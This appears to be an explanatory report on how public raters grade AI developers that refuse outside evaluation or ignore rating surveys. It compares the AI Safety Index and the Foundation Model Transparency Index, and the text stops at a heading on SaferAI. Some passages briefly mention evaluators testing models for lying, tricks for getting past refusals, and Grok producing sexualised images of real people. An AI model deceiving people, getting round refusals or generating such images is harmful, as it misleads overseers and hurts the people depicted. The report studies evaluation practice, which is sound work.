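# Rating AI developers that refuse outside evaluation, using only public information

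## What does it mean for an AI developer to refuse outside evaluation?

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Several independent bodies, called raters here, publish grades of how safely or openly these companies work, much as credit agencies grade borrowers. Some developers answer a rater's questions. Others do not, or do not let outsiders test a model before its release, so the rater has to work from published documents. A public-information rating is one that the rater makes without the developer's help, using only what anyone can read or test. Credit agencies issue something similar called an unsolicited rating, which the borrower did not request and which is often based on public accounts alone.

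### Raters, evaluators and their readers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Twice a year, its staff collect evidence on leading developers, and a panel of outside experts turns the evidence into letter grades. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores only how much a company tells the public about the data, computing power, testing and use of its main model. That index began at Stanford University in 2023. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer will watch for and what it will do if a model reaches them. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, has tracked what the leading companies do to avert catastrophic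 risks.

Raters judge companies and seldom test unreleased models themselves. Outside evaluators, who are people or organisations independent of the developer, test its models or examine its safety work. Two are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others are private, such as METR, a non-profit that studies how far models can act on their own, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure capabilities such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Some evaluations examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. The public mostly learns of the results from the system card (also called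 a model card), which the developer writes and publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. NPR found that details of how evaluators reached their results can be scant.

Wan and colleagues expect policymakers, journalists, business clients, consumers and investors to use their index. Most of these people have no access to an AI company's internal information. An insurer pricing a policy or a ministry choosing a supplier needs to know whether a developer's promised safeguards exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information is rarely enough to settle this. Published material seldom gives the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell from it whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper calls for auditors with deep access to confidential material. Until auditors have that access, readers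 can use ratings based on public sources.

For now, developers can mostly refuse outside evaluation. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law requires outside evaluation of models, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to using independent evaluators, unless a model has already been proven comparably safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law. But the audit will check whether the company meets its obligations under its own safety framework, rather than test new models before release.

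### Access before release

Pre-deployment access is an outside evaluator's access to a model before its release, which only the developer can grant. After release, anyone with an account can test the model. If the developer has also released the model's weights, meaning its parameters can be downloaded, anyone with enough computing power can run it on their own machines.

The timing of an evaluation matters because developers can still act on problems found before release. They can fix the model, test it again, and postpone the release if necessary. If the same problem is found a month later, people with bad intentions already have the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it if the weights are open.

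Developers can also give evaluators deeper access before release than customers will get. Released models have usually been trained to refuse harmful requests. If an evaluator with an ordinary account spends ten days trying to get help with a cyberattack and fails, the model may lack the skill, or the evaluator may have missed a trick that some user will later find. If the evaluator also fails with a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse, the likelier explanation is that the model lacks the skill, which tricks for getting past refusals would not supply. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* recommends for this reason that evaluators get somewhat deeper access than users will. Evaluators need deeper access still if someone might steal the weights or the developer might publish them, because anyone who holds the weights has full access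 to the model.

A drawback of early access is that evaluators have to rush to finish before the model's release, a deadline that people testing released models don't have. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

A developer may also cite "external experts" in a system card when those experts did less than an evaluation. In external red-teaming, as AI Lab Watch describes it, a developer lets several subject experts probe the model however they like, for roughly ten hours each. An evaluation team runs standardised, partly automated tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. Both are useful, but red-teaming alone does not count as an outside evaluation of what a model can do.

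Outside evaluation is a recent practice. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but then seems to have had no special access to new models, according to AI Lab Watch's account of practice up to early 2024. That account includes only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute could name outside testers for the main models of four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This change affects how much readers can infer from a refusal, because a lack of access does not distinguish one company from another when almost no developer grants it.

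### What a single flag can hide

Some ratings carry a non-engagement flag, a mark showing that the developer did not cooperate with the rater or with outside evaluators. Those are already two different things. Survey non-response is a developer's failure to answer a rater's questionnaire, which in the Future of Life Institute's case means 35 questions sent by e-mail. Refusing access means keeping an unreleased product out of a stranger's hands. Behind the one mark there may be any of seven situations:

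- The developer declined the rater's survey. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues record some of the reasons that companies gave: one did not view itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.
- The developer never replied. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not respond to the same invitation.
- The developer refused a named evaluator. An invented example: a non-profit asks for two weeks with a company's next model, and the company writes back that it is taking no outside testers for this release.
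- The developer gave one evaluator access and not another. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic kept this model from the UK institute while granting access to similar US organisations.
- Nobody asked. An invented example: a small developer releases a capable model in a country where no evaluator is active, and no request ever reaches it.
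- A government asked the developer to hold back. An invented example: a ministry asks a company not to show its next model to foreign evaluators, and the company complies.
- Outside testing took place and the developer did not publish it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings "remain internal", because certain evaluators, government ones included, prefer not to share them in full. OpenAI at least discloses that the tests happened. A developer that kept quiet about the testing too would look, from outside, exactly like one that had never done any.

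Often the rater cannot tell which of these has happened. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI sent no answers to the Summer 2026 survey. The Future of Life Institute writes that xAI "failed to submit" and that the other three "did not submit a response". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that all four "did not respond". Neither source's wording distinguishes a deliberate refusal from an unread e-mail.

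Whether a company responds can also change over time. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta was the only one of five American companies that had not answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. By the following summer, Meta had answered and xAI had not. Zhipu AI did not respond to the transparency index in 2025 but completed the institute's 2026 survey under its new name, Z.ai.

How a developer deals with raters is also a poor guide to how it deals with evaluators. Anthropic submitted no report to the 2025 transparency index, so Wan and colleagues assembled one from public documents. Yet the UK institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the next year. Z.ai, by contrast, answered the 2026 survey but said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

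### Missing evidence and known absence

That answer from Z.ai gives a rater grounds to say that the company does no outside testing before release, which makes its entry a known absence. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet on such testing reads "No public mention". This is missing evidence, because the rater cannot tell whether they do it. The reader knows about Z.ai's practice only because Z.ai cooperated, while the rater can still give its three silent competitors the benefit of the doubt.

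When a company says it commissioned no outside tests, the institute cannot verify the answer, and the answer may not cover tests that someone else paid for. It still differs from having no answer. The institute concedes that its reliance on public information makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

"No public evidence" can mean that the developer published nothing or that the rater missed what it published. For the six companies that sent in no report, Wan and colleagues searched public sources by hand and also had an AI agent search the same sources. Across 100 indicators, the agent found relevant information that the human team had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, and it missed information the team had found on 8.

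Suppose a rating gives one point for each of ten practices. The rater finds that a developer follows four of them and does not follow two, and it has no evidence on the other four. The true score could be anywhere from 4 to 8. These two figures are the bounds, the lowest and highest scores compatible with the evidence. If the rater publishes only the 4, it has counted every practice without evidence as one the developer does not follow.

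A reader who finds no public evidence of outside evaluation and concludes that none took place is making an inference. Its strength depends on how likely the developer would have been to publish an evaluation, and the rater to find it. Companies like to advertise favourable outside tests, so silence is some evidence that there were none. It is weaker evidence when the evaluator is a government body that wants its findings kept private.

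People also infer that a developer that refused is unsafe. This inference needs its own support, because it holds only if developers with something to hide refuse more often than careful ones. A well-known argument called unravelling predicts that they will. If good organisations disclose, silence looks like bad news, so the next best disclose too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The argument applies poorly when a government has asked a developer to hold back, because the developer might comply whatever the state of its model. A blank cell can't support the inference either, because it doesn't show that anyone was refused, or even that anyone asked.

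## How does the AI Safety Index grade companies that do not answer?

The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade each company from A to F, with no option for "not enough evidence". A company that ignores the institute's survey therefore still gets a grade, based on whatever public information the staff could find.

The Future of Life Institute lists four editions of the AI Safety Index, dated November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The first covered six companies, and the latest, Summer 2026, covers nine. In the first edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted on a forum under the title *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

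### From evidence to grade

The institute chooses the companies, and a company can't leave the index by declining to take part. For Summer 2026 the staff looked at how capable each company's models were on a public leaderboard on 11 April, and at whether the company was still investing in new ones. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

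- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how the company tests its main model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published framework, on indicators that the institute borrows from SaferAI.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of far more capable systems.
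- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure (one indicator) and its treatment of whistleblowers (three).
- Information Sharing (10): published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying.

Most of the evidence comes from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and the press. To fill gaps, the institute e-mailed its 35-question survey to the companies on 20 April. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing policies, and six are about outside testing before release. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

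The staff arranged the information they had on grading sheets, with a cell for each company under each indicator, and sent the sheets to seven reviewers. Most are professors, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter grade for the whole domain and decide for themselves which indicators matter most. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

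The published letter grades are consistent with rounding down. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, which lowered its scorecard grade from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. (A sentence elsewhere in the Summer report still gives OpenAI a C+.) Very small effects on a score can therefore change the letter grade when the score is near a boundary.

### What silence costs

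Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were the only companies that did not answer the survey. The scorecard has a row for survey responses, which flags non-engagement, but the institute also counts non-response in the grade itself, because answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

If reviewers weigh all the indicators in a domain equally, though they don't have to, that one indicator makes up a tenth of its domain and a sixtieth of the overall grade, or about 0.07 points. (The institute's website puts the top of the scale at 4.0, not 4.3, but the result still rounds to 0.07.) This is small compared with the 2.33 points between Anthropic at the top and Mistral at the bottom. But xAI scored 0.65 and a D- starts at 0.7, so on this assumption full credit for answering would have lifted xAI to 0.72 and turned its F into a D-. DeepSeek and Mistral would still have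 failed.

Giving companies credit for answering is reasonable in a domain about openness, since answering is a form of openness. But the credit also counts toward the overall grade, which readers take as a measure of safety, and it is harder to defend there.

Companies that do not answer the survey also lose marks indirectly, because their answers would have provided evidence for other indicators. Whistleblowing is the clearest example. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta gave the institute material to grade by describing their policies in the survey or by publishing related documents, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. With equal weights, the indicator for the quality of the whistleblower policy is worth up to 0.18 points of the overall score, more than twice as much as answering the survey, because Governance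 has only four indicators. The indicator for outside testing before release is worth up to 0.12 points.

These figures are upper limits, because a company that answers with bad news or a poor policy gains little. Nobody appears to have measured the actual effect of answering. The institute could do so by giving some reviewers the same sheets without the survey answers and comparing the grades.

Because the institute has to take companies at their word, a company can earn marks for describing a practice it barely follows, while one that follows the practice but says nothing about it earns none. The institute also leaves out some important practices because companies rarely disclose them. For example, it does not grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, and instead looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models.

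### The F in Risk Assessment

The sheet on outside testing before release best shows how the panel treats missing evidence, because it has named testers, an admission and several blanks side by side.

| Company | Survey | Entry on outside testing before release | Risk Assessment | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered | UK AI Security Institute | C+ | 2.67 | 2.66 |
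| OpenAI | Answered | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Answered | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Answered | None commissioned | F | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No answer | "No public mention" | F | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | No answer | "Not specified in the system card" | D- | 1.17 | 0.65 |
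| DeepSeek | No answer | "No public mention" | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No answer | "No public mention" | F | Not covered | 0.33 |

Z.ai, which admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing, got an F in this domain, as did three companies that told the institute nothing. Neither Z.ai's honesty nor the other companies' silence affected their grades.

Z.ai also had little to show on the domain's five other indicators, so the F can't be attributed to the testing entry alone. The staff found no details of dangerous-capability tests for its GLM-5 model except a score on a public hacking benchmark, which they judged unrelated to risk assessment. They also found no bug bounty programme, which would pay outsiders to report flaws.

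xAI did slightly better without answering. Its system card for Grok 4.1 gives results for tests of biology, chemistry and hacking knowledge and of the model's tendency to deceive, and describes testing a version with the safeguards removed. One reviewer still saw "gaping holes" in this, including the lack of any data on whether the model could speed up AI research. The likeliest reason for xAI's D- is that it published a document with some tests in it.

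The wording of the scale helps explain why Z.ai and the silent companies received the same grade. For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." A reviewer could apply the first half to a company known to do no assessment, and also to one whose assessments, if any exist, the reviewer has never seen. A blank cell can't support the second half, which is about what is happening inside the company. But the scale has no other grade for a row of blanks, so a reviewer who must choose a letter is left with an F. A reader who sees that F has to go back to the sheets to find out whether the company is known to do no assessment or the evidence is just missing.

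The institute's written findings also treat a company's silence as evidence that it did not do something. One indicator is about human uplift trials, experiments that compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. For eight of the nine companies, the entry is "Not Mentioned". Anthropic is the only company for which the staff had grounds to say that the tests of its current model included no such trial. Yet the findings state that "no company conducts human uplift trials" for the models in the index, when the sheet shows only that eight companies did not mention one. The claim may well be true, since a company that had paid for such a trial would have reason to publish it.

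### Comparing the companies that answered with those that did not

The mean overall score is 1.83 for the five companies that answered and 0.58 for the four that did not. This gap of 1.25 points does not necessarily mean that the companies that did not answer are less safe.

Part of the 1.25-point gap between the companies that answered and those that did not exists because the institute gives marks for answering. With equal weights, this direct credit accounts for at most 0.07 points. The cells that the answers filled account for a further, unknown amount.

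Current Harms grades offer a rough check on how much silence lowers a company's score, because cooperation matters least in that domain. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that the institute can look up, the companies' public terms of service and news reports. If silence had produced most of the overall gap between the companies that answered and those that did not, the gap in this domain should be much smaller, but it is not. Converting the published letters back to numbers gives a mean of 1.82 for the first group and 0.60 for the second, a gap of 1.22. So the two groups seem to differ in more than their willingness to answer. For example, Mistral's model refused far fewer harmful requests than most, scoring 0.40 out of 1 on Stanford's AIR-Bench, where OpenAI's scored 0.93.

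With only nine companies, though, a few determine the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have led the index in the last two editions, and they publish far more about their testing than most of the others. Without those three, the companies that answered are Meta and Z.ai, which average 1.10, and the gap falls to 0.52.

Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey, is most comparable to Z.ai, which did. Both are Chinese, and neither has published a safety framework. Their overall scores are 0.87 and 0.88. Alibaba's model also had the highest average on another Stanford benchmark, HELM Safety, at 0.98. Meta answered the survey but had no results on any of the four benchmarks that the institute used. Survey non-response is therefore a poor guide to how a company's model behaves in tests or how much evidence the panel had about it.

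An apparent error in the table of incidents may affect the comparison between Alibaba and Z.ai. Alibaba's row lists emergency-response measures that the institute attributes to question 32 of the survey, but Alibaba did not return the survey. The list may belong in Z.ai's row, since the institute elsewhere praises Z.ai for its "incident-response infrastructure". If so, the reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's answer.

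### Meta and xAI since Winter 2025

Two companies changed whether they answered the survey between the last two editions, and comparing each with its earlier self is a more interesting test than comparing different companies at one moment. Meta began answering and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth to seventh. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also counted five participating companies in Winter 2025, so the total stayed the same.

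The change in ranks looks larger than the change in scores. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17, Z.ai 1.12 and Meta 1.10, so 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Since then Meta has gained 0.22 points and xAI has lost 0.52. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its score.

Some of Meta's gain probably comes from answering. Its Information Sharing grade rose from a D- in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a D+ now. That is a rise of 0.6 points within the domain, and the indicator for answering could account for up to 0.43 of it. But Meta also published a good deal in the meantime. Its new safety report on the Muse Spark model covers biological, chemical and cyber risks as well as loss of control, and reviewers praised its expanded safety framework for "strong threat modeling". Its grades for Risk Assessment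 and Safety Frameworks rose too. Its Current Harms grade fell from a D+ to a D- after the institute added indicators for incidents and military use. One reviewer mentioned a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety.

The panel seems to have graded the weaker companies more harshly this time, whether or not they answered the survey. xAI, which did not answer, fell most in Information Sharing, from a C to a D, and in Governance, from a D to an F. Its missing survey could explain these drops, because three of the four Governance indicators are about whistleblowing, as are nearly half of the survey's questions. But other companies had similar drops that a missing survey can't explain. Z.ai answered and still fell from a C- to a D in Information Sharing and from a D to an F in Governance. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points overall, slightly more than xAI.

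xAI also had a bad half-year for other reasons. In January 2026 its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, about 6,700 an hour in one count that the institute cites, and three teenagers later sued the company. This can explain only a little of the fall, as xAI already had an F in Current Harms in Winter 2025. Reviewers also faulted its safety framework for naming nobody with the authority to stop a release, and the institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

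Nobody can tell exactly how much of these changes came from survey answers, new documents, incidents or stricter marking. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and reviewers choose their own weights. One of the seven reviewers, Robert Trager of Oxford, is new to the panel. Meta's rise and xAI's fall are consistent with companies getting higher grades for answering the survey, but they don't show how much answering raises a grade.

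### Gaps that the panel treats differently

The institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, and this difficulty divided its reviewers on whistleblowing. Some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that there were also no reports of these companies punishing anyone for speaking up. Both observations are correct, but neither shows whether the companies would protect an engineer who raised a safety concern.

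All three companies got an F in Governance. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. Alibaba may have earned some credit for having a policy, even though reviewers found that its record did not match the policy. A company with a known failure therefore scored above three with no known failures. Those three may have behaved well, or journalists may simply not have investigated them.

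Missing information does not always count against a company. One indicator covers access to fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards. If a company publishes nothing about such access, the institute assumes it offers none. This assumption favours the company because offering access is a risk.

The index can also credit companies for what Chinese law requires. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each have a "Yes" for watermarking (marking text or images as machine-made). The institute's evidence is a 2025 national standard that requires such labels and the government's enforcement of it, not anything the companies reported. Mistral has no comparable entry about the law and is marked "None found".

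The institute includes a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards in each grading sheet because American companies often set out their safety practices in voluntary public commitments, whereas Chinese companies respond more to regulators. A reviewer who looked only for voluntary commitments might mistake a difference between legal systems for a difference in care. Reviewers may use the summary as background, but it does not determine any grade.

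Chinese rules require security assessments before a company deploys a model, so a model with a blank under outside testing may still have been checked. The requirement is weaker evidence that anyone checked for catastrophic risks. According to the institute, no binding national rule explicitly deals with the frontier dangers that Risk Assessment covers, such as help with biological weapons. A draft standard from Shanghai lists several of them but is not yet in force. All three Chinese companies got an F in Risk Assessment.

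### A rater that also campaigns

A company might refuse to answer because it disagrees with the institute's positions on AI policy, some of which appear in the index. One Information Sharing indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. The report's conclusion also urges companies to honour their earlier promises to pause. A company that considers these positions mistaken may not want to help produce the grades, however careful its own testing is.

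The institute's main defence is that outside experts set the grades, using evidence it gives them. It says it chose these experts for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the first edition's purpose was "not to shame anybody". The separation between the institute and the grading is incomplete, because the institute chooses the indicators and some of the experts are campaigners themselves. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates regulation of AI, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

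The institute's views also affect the scores less than one might expect. With equal weights, the indicator for the superintelligence statement is worth 0.07 points, the same as answering the survey. The Existential Safety domain reflects the institute's concerns most directly, but dropping it would not much help the companies that did not answer the survey. All of them got an F there, as did Meta and Z.ai. If each F counts as zero, Mistral's average over the other five domains is 0.40, still the lowest of any company.

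Mistral is the only one of the four that commented in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP. Asked about its last place, Mistral said the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open weights, which the index counts against a developer because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. But the index also counts open weights in the developer's favour under privacy, because customers can run the model on their own machines. Mistral's complaint doesn't explain its weak benchmark results, since Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model and scored 0.94 on the test where Mistral scored 0.40.

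Mistral commented on its grade but did not say why it left the survey unanswered. Tegmark told AFP that the institute "reached out many, many times". If so, Mistral probably didn't just overlook an e-mail, but disagreement, lack of time and a wish to hide something all remain possible reasons.

The institute's advocacy is a weaker explanation for why xAI did not answer. The institute added only two indicators for Summer 2026, on incidents and military use, so the one on superintelligence was already in the Winter 2025 edition, for which xAI did answer the survey. xAI may have noticed that indicator and objected to it only after the Winter edition came out, but Meta had access to the same edition and began to answer.

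## How do other public ratings handle companies that do not take part?

The Future of Life Institute grades every company it selects, whether or not the company answers its survey. Stanford's transparency index team scored six of the companies that sent in no report for 2025 and left out ten others. SaferAI rates only companies that have published a safety framework, so a company can stay out of its ratings by not publishing one. By contrast, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch gave DeepSeek, which has no framework, 0% for planning and for sharing information about risks.

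These raters also measure different things. A low score for a silent company is easier to defend if the rating measures what the company has published than if it measures how safe the company is.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023

The index covers companies that build foundation models, which are large AI models that can serve as the basis for many products. The team has changed how it gathers evidence with each edition. In October 2023 it searched for public information on ten companies, scored them on 100 indicators, and let the companies rebut their scores before publication. The average score was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54.

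For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked 19 companies to write reports on themselves, and 14 agreed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covers only those 14, so a company could avoid a score that year by declining. The average score rose to 58.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only seven of the 23 companies its team contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report. This was 30%, down from 74% the year before. If the team had again scored only volunteers, the index would have had no entry for Anthropic, xAI or any Chinese company. The team therefore wrote reports itself for six companies it considered important: Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney (to cover image models) and Mistral (to cover Europe).

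The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, got no score. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, although one company that declined said this type of transparency was not appropriate for such companies.

The average fell to 40.69 in 2025, still the latest edition on the project's website, partly because the team scored a different set of companies. The average for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than two points, because IBM and Writer gained nearly as much as the other five lost. The 2025 average also includes four companies that were scored for the first time and did not volunteer, and they average only 21.5. The team also changed all but nine of the 100 indicators from 2024, making several stricter.

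### How the team scores an indicator

Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good enough disclosure. One indicator is whether the company discloses which outside bodies evaluated its model before release. Two members of the team independently score each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

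If the team finds no disclosure, the company gets a 0. A company that openly declines to disclose something also gets a 0, even if it explains why. Google, for example, told the team that it keeps its computing figures private because competitors could use them to work out its approach.

A company still earns the point if it says it does not have the information and names whoever does, as when a developer rents its computers and only the owner knows how much energy they use. The team also generally gives the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so. A company that says nothing gets a 0, even if it is bound by the same contract, because the team has no way of knowing.

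The team sends every company its scored report before publication, even if the company did not write the report itself. In 2025, companies had a week to give a first response, and many then discussed their scores by e-mail or in online meetings. Wan and colleagues report that, on average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. A few of the changes came from the team making its scoring more consistent.

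Anthropic and DeepSeek responded at this stage although neither had written a report, so their scores are not based only on public information. Wan and colleagues mention no such response from Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral or xAI, which have the four lowest scores in the index.

The AI agent that helped the team search for information on the six companies was much more useful on some subjects than others. On how companies distribute and monitor their models, it found material the team had missed for 3 to 14 indicators per company. It added almost nothing on training data and computing power, probably because finding that information requires reading a few long documents closely. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the team still had to check everything it found.

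### What a company gains by writing its own report

| Company | Who wrote the 2025 report | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Index team | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | Index team | 32 | New |
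| Meta | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Index team | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Index team | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Index team | 14 | New |
| xAI | Index team | 14 | New |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures above fit the published average.)

The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54.1, and the six that wrote none average 25.0, a gap of 29.1 points. Without IBM, whose 95 is the highest score in the index's history, the gap is 22.3. Without Writer and AI21 Labs as well, it is 11.5. The remaining four report-writers (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) all score below Anthropic, which wrote no report.

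Wan and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to companies using their reports to disclose things that the team could not have found, such as how they organise the staff who build their models. For 59% of the indicators about training data, computing power and other resources, only companies that wrote their own report scored a point, compared with about a fifth of the indicators in the rest of the index. IBM also affects this comparison, because it was the only company to score on all 34 indicators about resources.

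The other explanation is that companies that did not write a report are less open in general. To test this, the team looked at six indicators where a report cannot help much because they cover things that must already be public, such as the terms of use and downloadable weights. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on average, and those that did not scored 3.5. If the gap were proportionally as large across the whole index, it would be about 18 points instead of 29. Six indicators and 13 companies are too few for a reliable estimate, but the test suggests that both explanations are partly right.

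Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, but their score changes do not reliably show how much a report affects a score. Anthropic lost only 5 points, but it helped the team extensively after the first round of scoring. Mistral lost 37 points, but the model under review had also changed from one with open weights to one without. Meta lost 29 points despite writing a report in both years.

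### New information on 16.6 indicators

The 2024 edition gives the best evidence of how much a rater can miss by using only public information. In 2023 the team could count only what companies had already made public. The next year, companies wrote their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company assessed in both years disclosed something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned roughly half of their points from new information.

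Much of the information concerned the computing power used in training, how companies enforced their rules for users, and the people who produce training data. Several companies said that they did not use human labour for their data. Without their help, a rater could not have told these companies from ones that employed thousands of people for this work and did not disclose it.

If each of these disclosures earned a point, a score based only on public information would have been about 17 points lower on average. That is a large difference, given that the index's average score rose by 21 points between the two editions.

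Adding 17 points to the score of a company that did not cooperate would still be a mistake. The figure is an average across companies that had all agreed to write reports, and companies that refuse may be willing to disclose less. The companies also differed widely from one another, and more than half of the indicators have changed since.

Adding the points to a safety grade would be worse. In a transparency index, a disclosure counts in the company's favour whatever it reveals. A developer that discloses very low pay for its data workers can earn the same point as one that discloses generous pay. But a developer that tells a safety rater it has never tested its model for help with biological weapons may get a lower grade. Raising a silent company's safety grade would therefore mean assuming that its unknown answers are good. A rater can avoid guessing in either direction by publishing bounds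 on the grade.

### What a low transparency score shows

The team can fairly give a silent company a low score because a company that has published nothing about its training data is not transparent about it, whatever its reasons. For example, one indicator covers whether a developer measures and discloses how far its training data overlaps with the questions used to test the model. A developer fails if it never measured the overlap or if it kept the result private. The team doesn't need to know which happened, because the public has no result in either case.

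The score can still be wrong if the team overlooks something a company has published, especially if the company publishes in a language other than English. A Chinese-speaking team member did extra searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Wan and colleagues concede that some differences between American and other companies may come from relying on English searches. They also suspect that some indicators assume Western arrangements, and that Chinese companies may answer to their government in ways the index does not capture.

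Low transparency is much weaker evidence about safety. For example, 16 companies had promised the US government to protect their model weights from theft, but at the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some because the index's team had asked. A reader who had taken the earlier silence to mean they had no security would probably have been wrong about some of these companies.

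Companies with similar transparency scores can also disclose quite different things. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32. DeepSeek earned 75% of the points for basic information about its model and 44% of those for computing power, while OpenAI earned none in either category. OpenAI earned 80% of the points for safeguards built into the model and 60% of those for risks, while DeepSeek earned 20% in each. Someone worried about dangerous uses would learn more from OpenAI's disclosures, even though the totals are close. The Future of Life Institute's index from the same month separated the two companies much more clearly.

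Raters can score the same decision in opposite directions. For example, publishing a model's weights earns a point for transparency but can count against a developer in the AI Safety Index.

Public transparency may also become a worse guide to safety as companies tell governments more in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A developer that gives a regulator detailed test results but publishes nothing should score badly on public transparency, even though the regulator would know about the risks and have the power to act on them.

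### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

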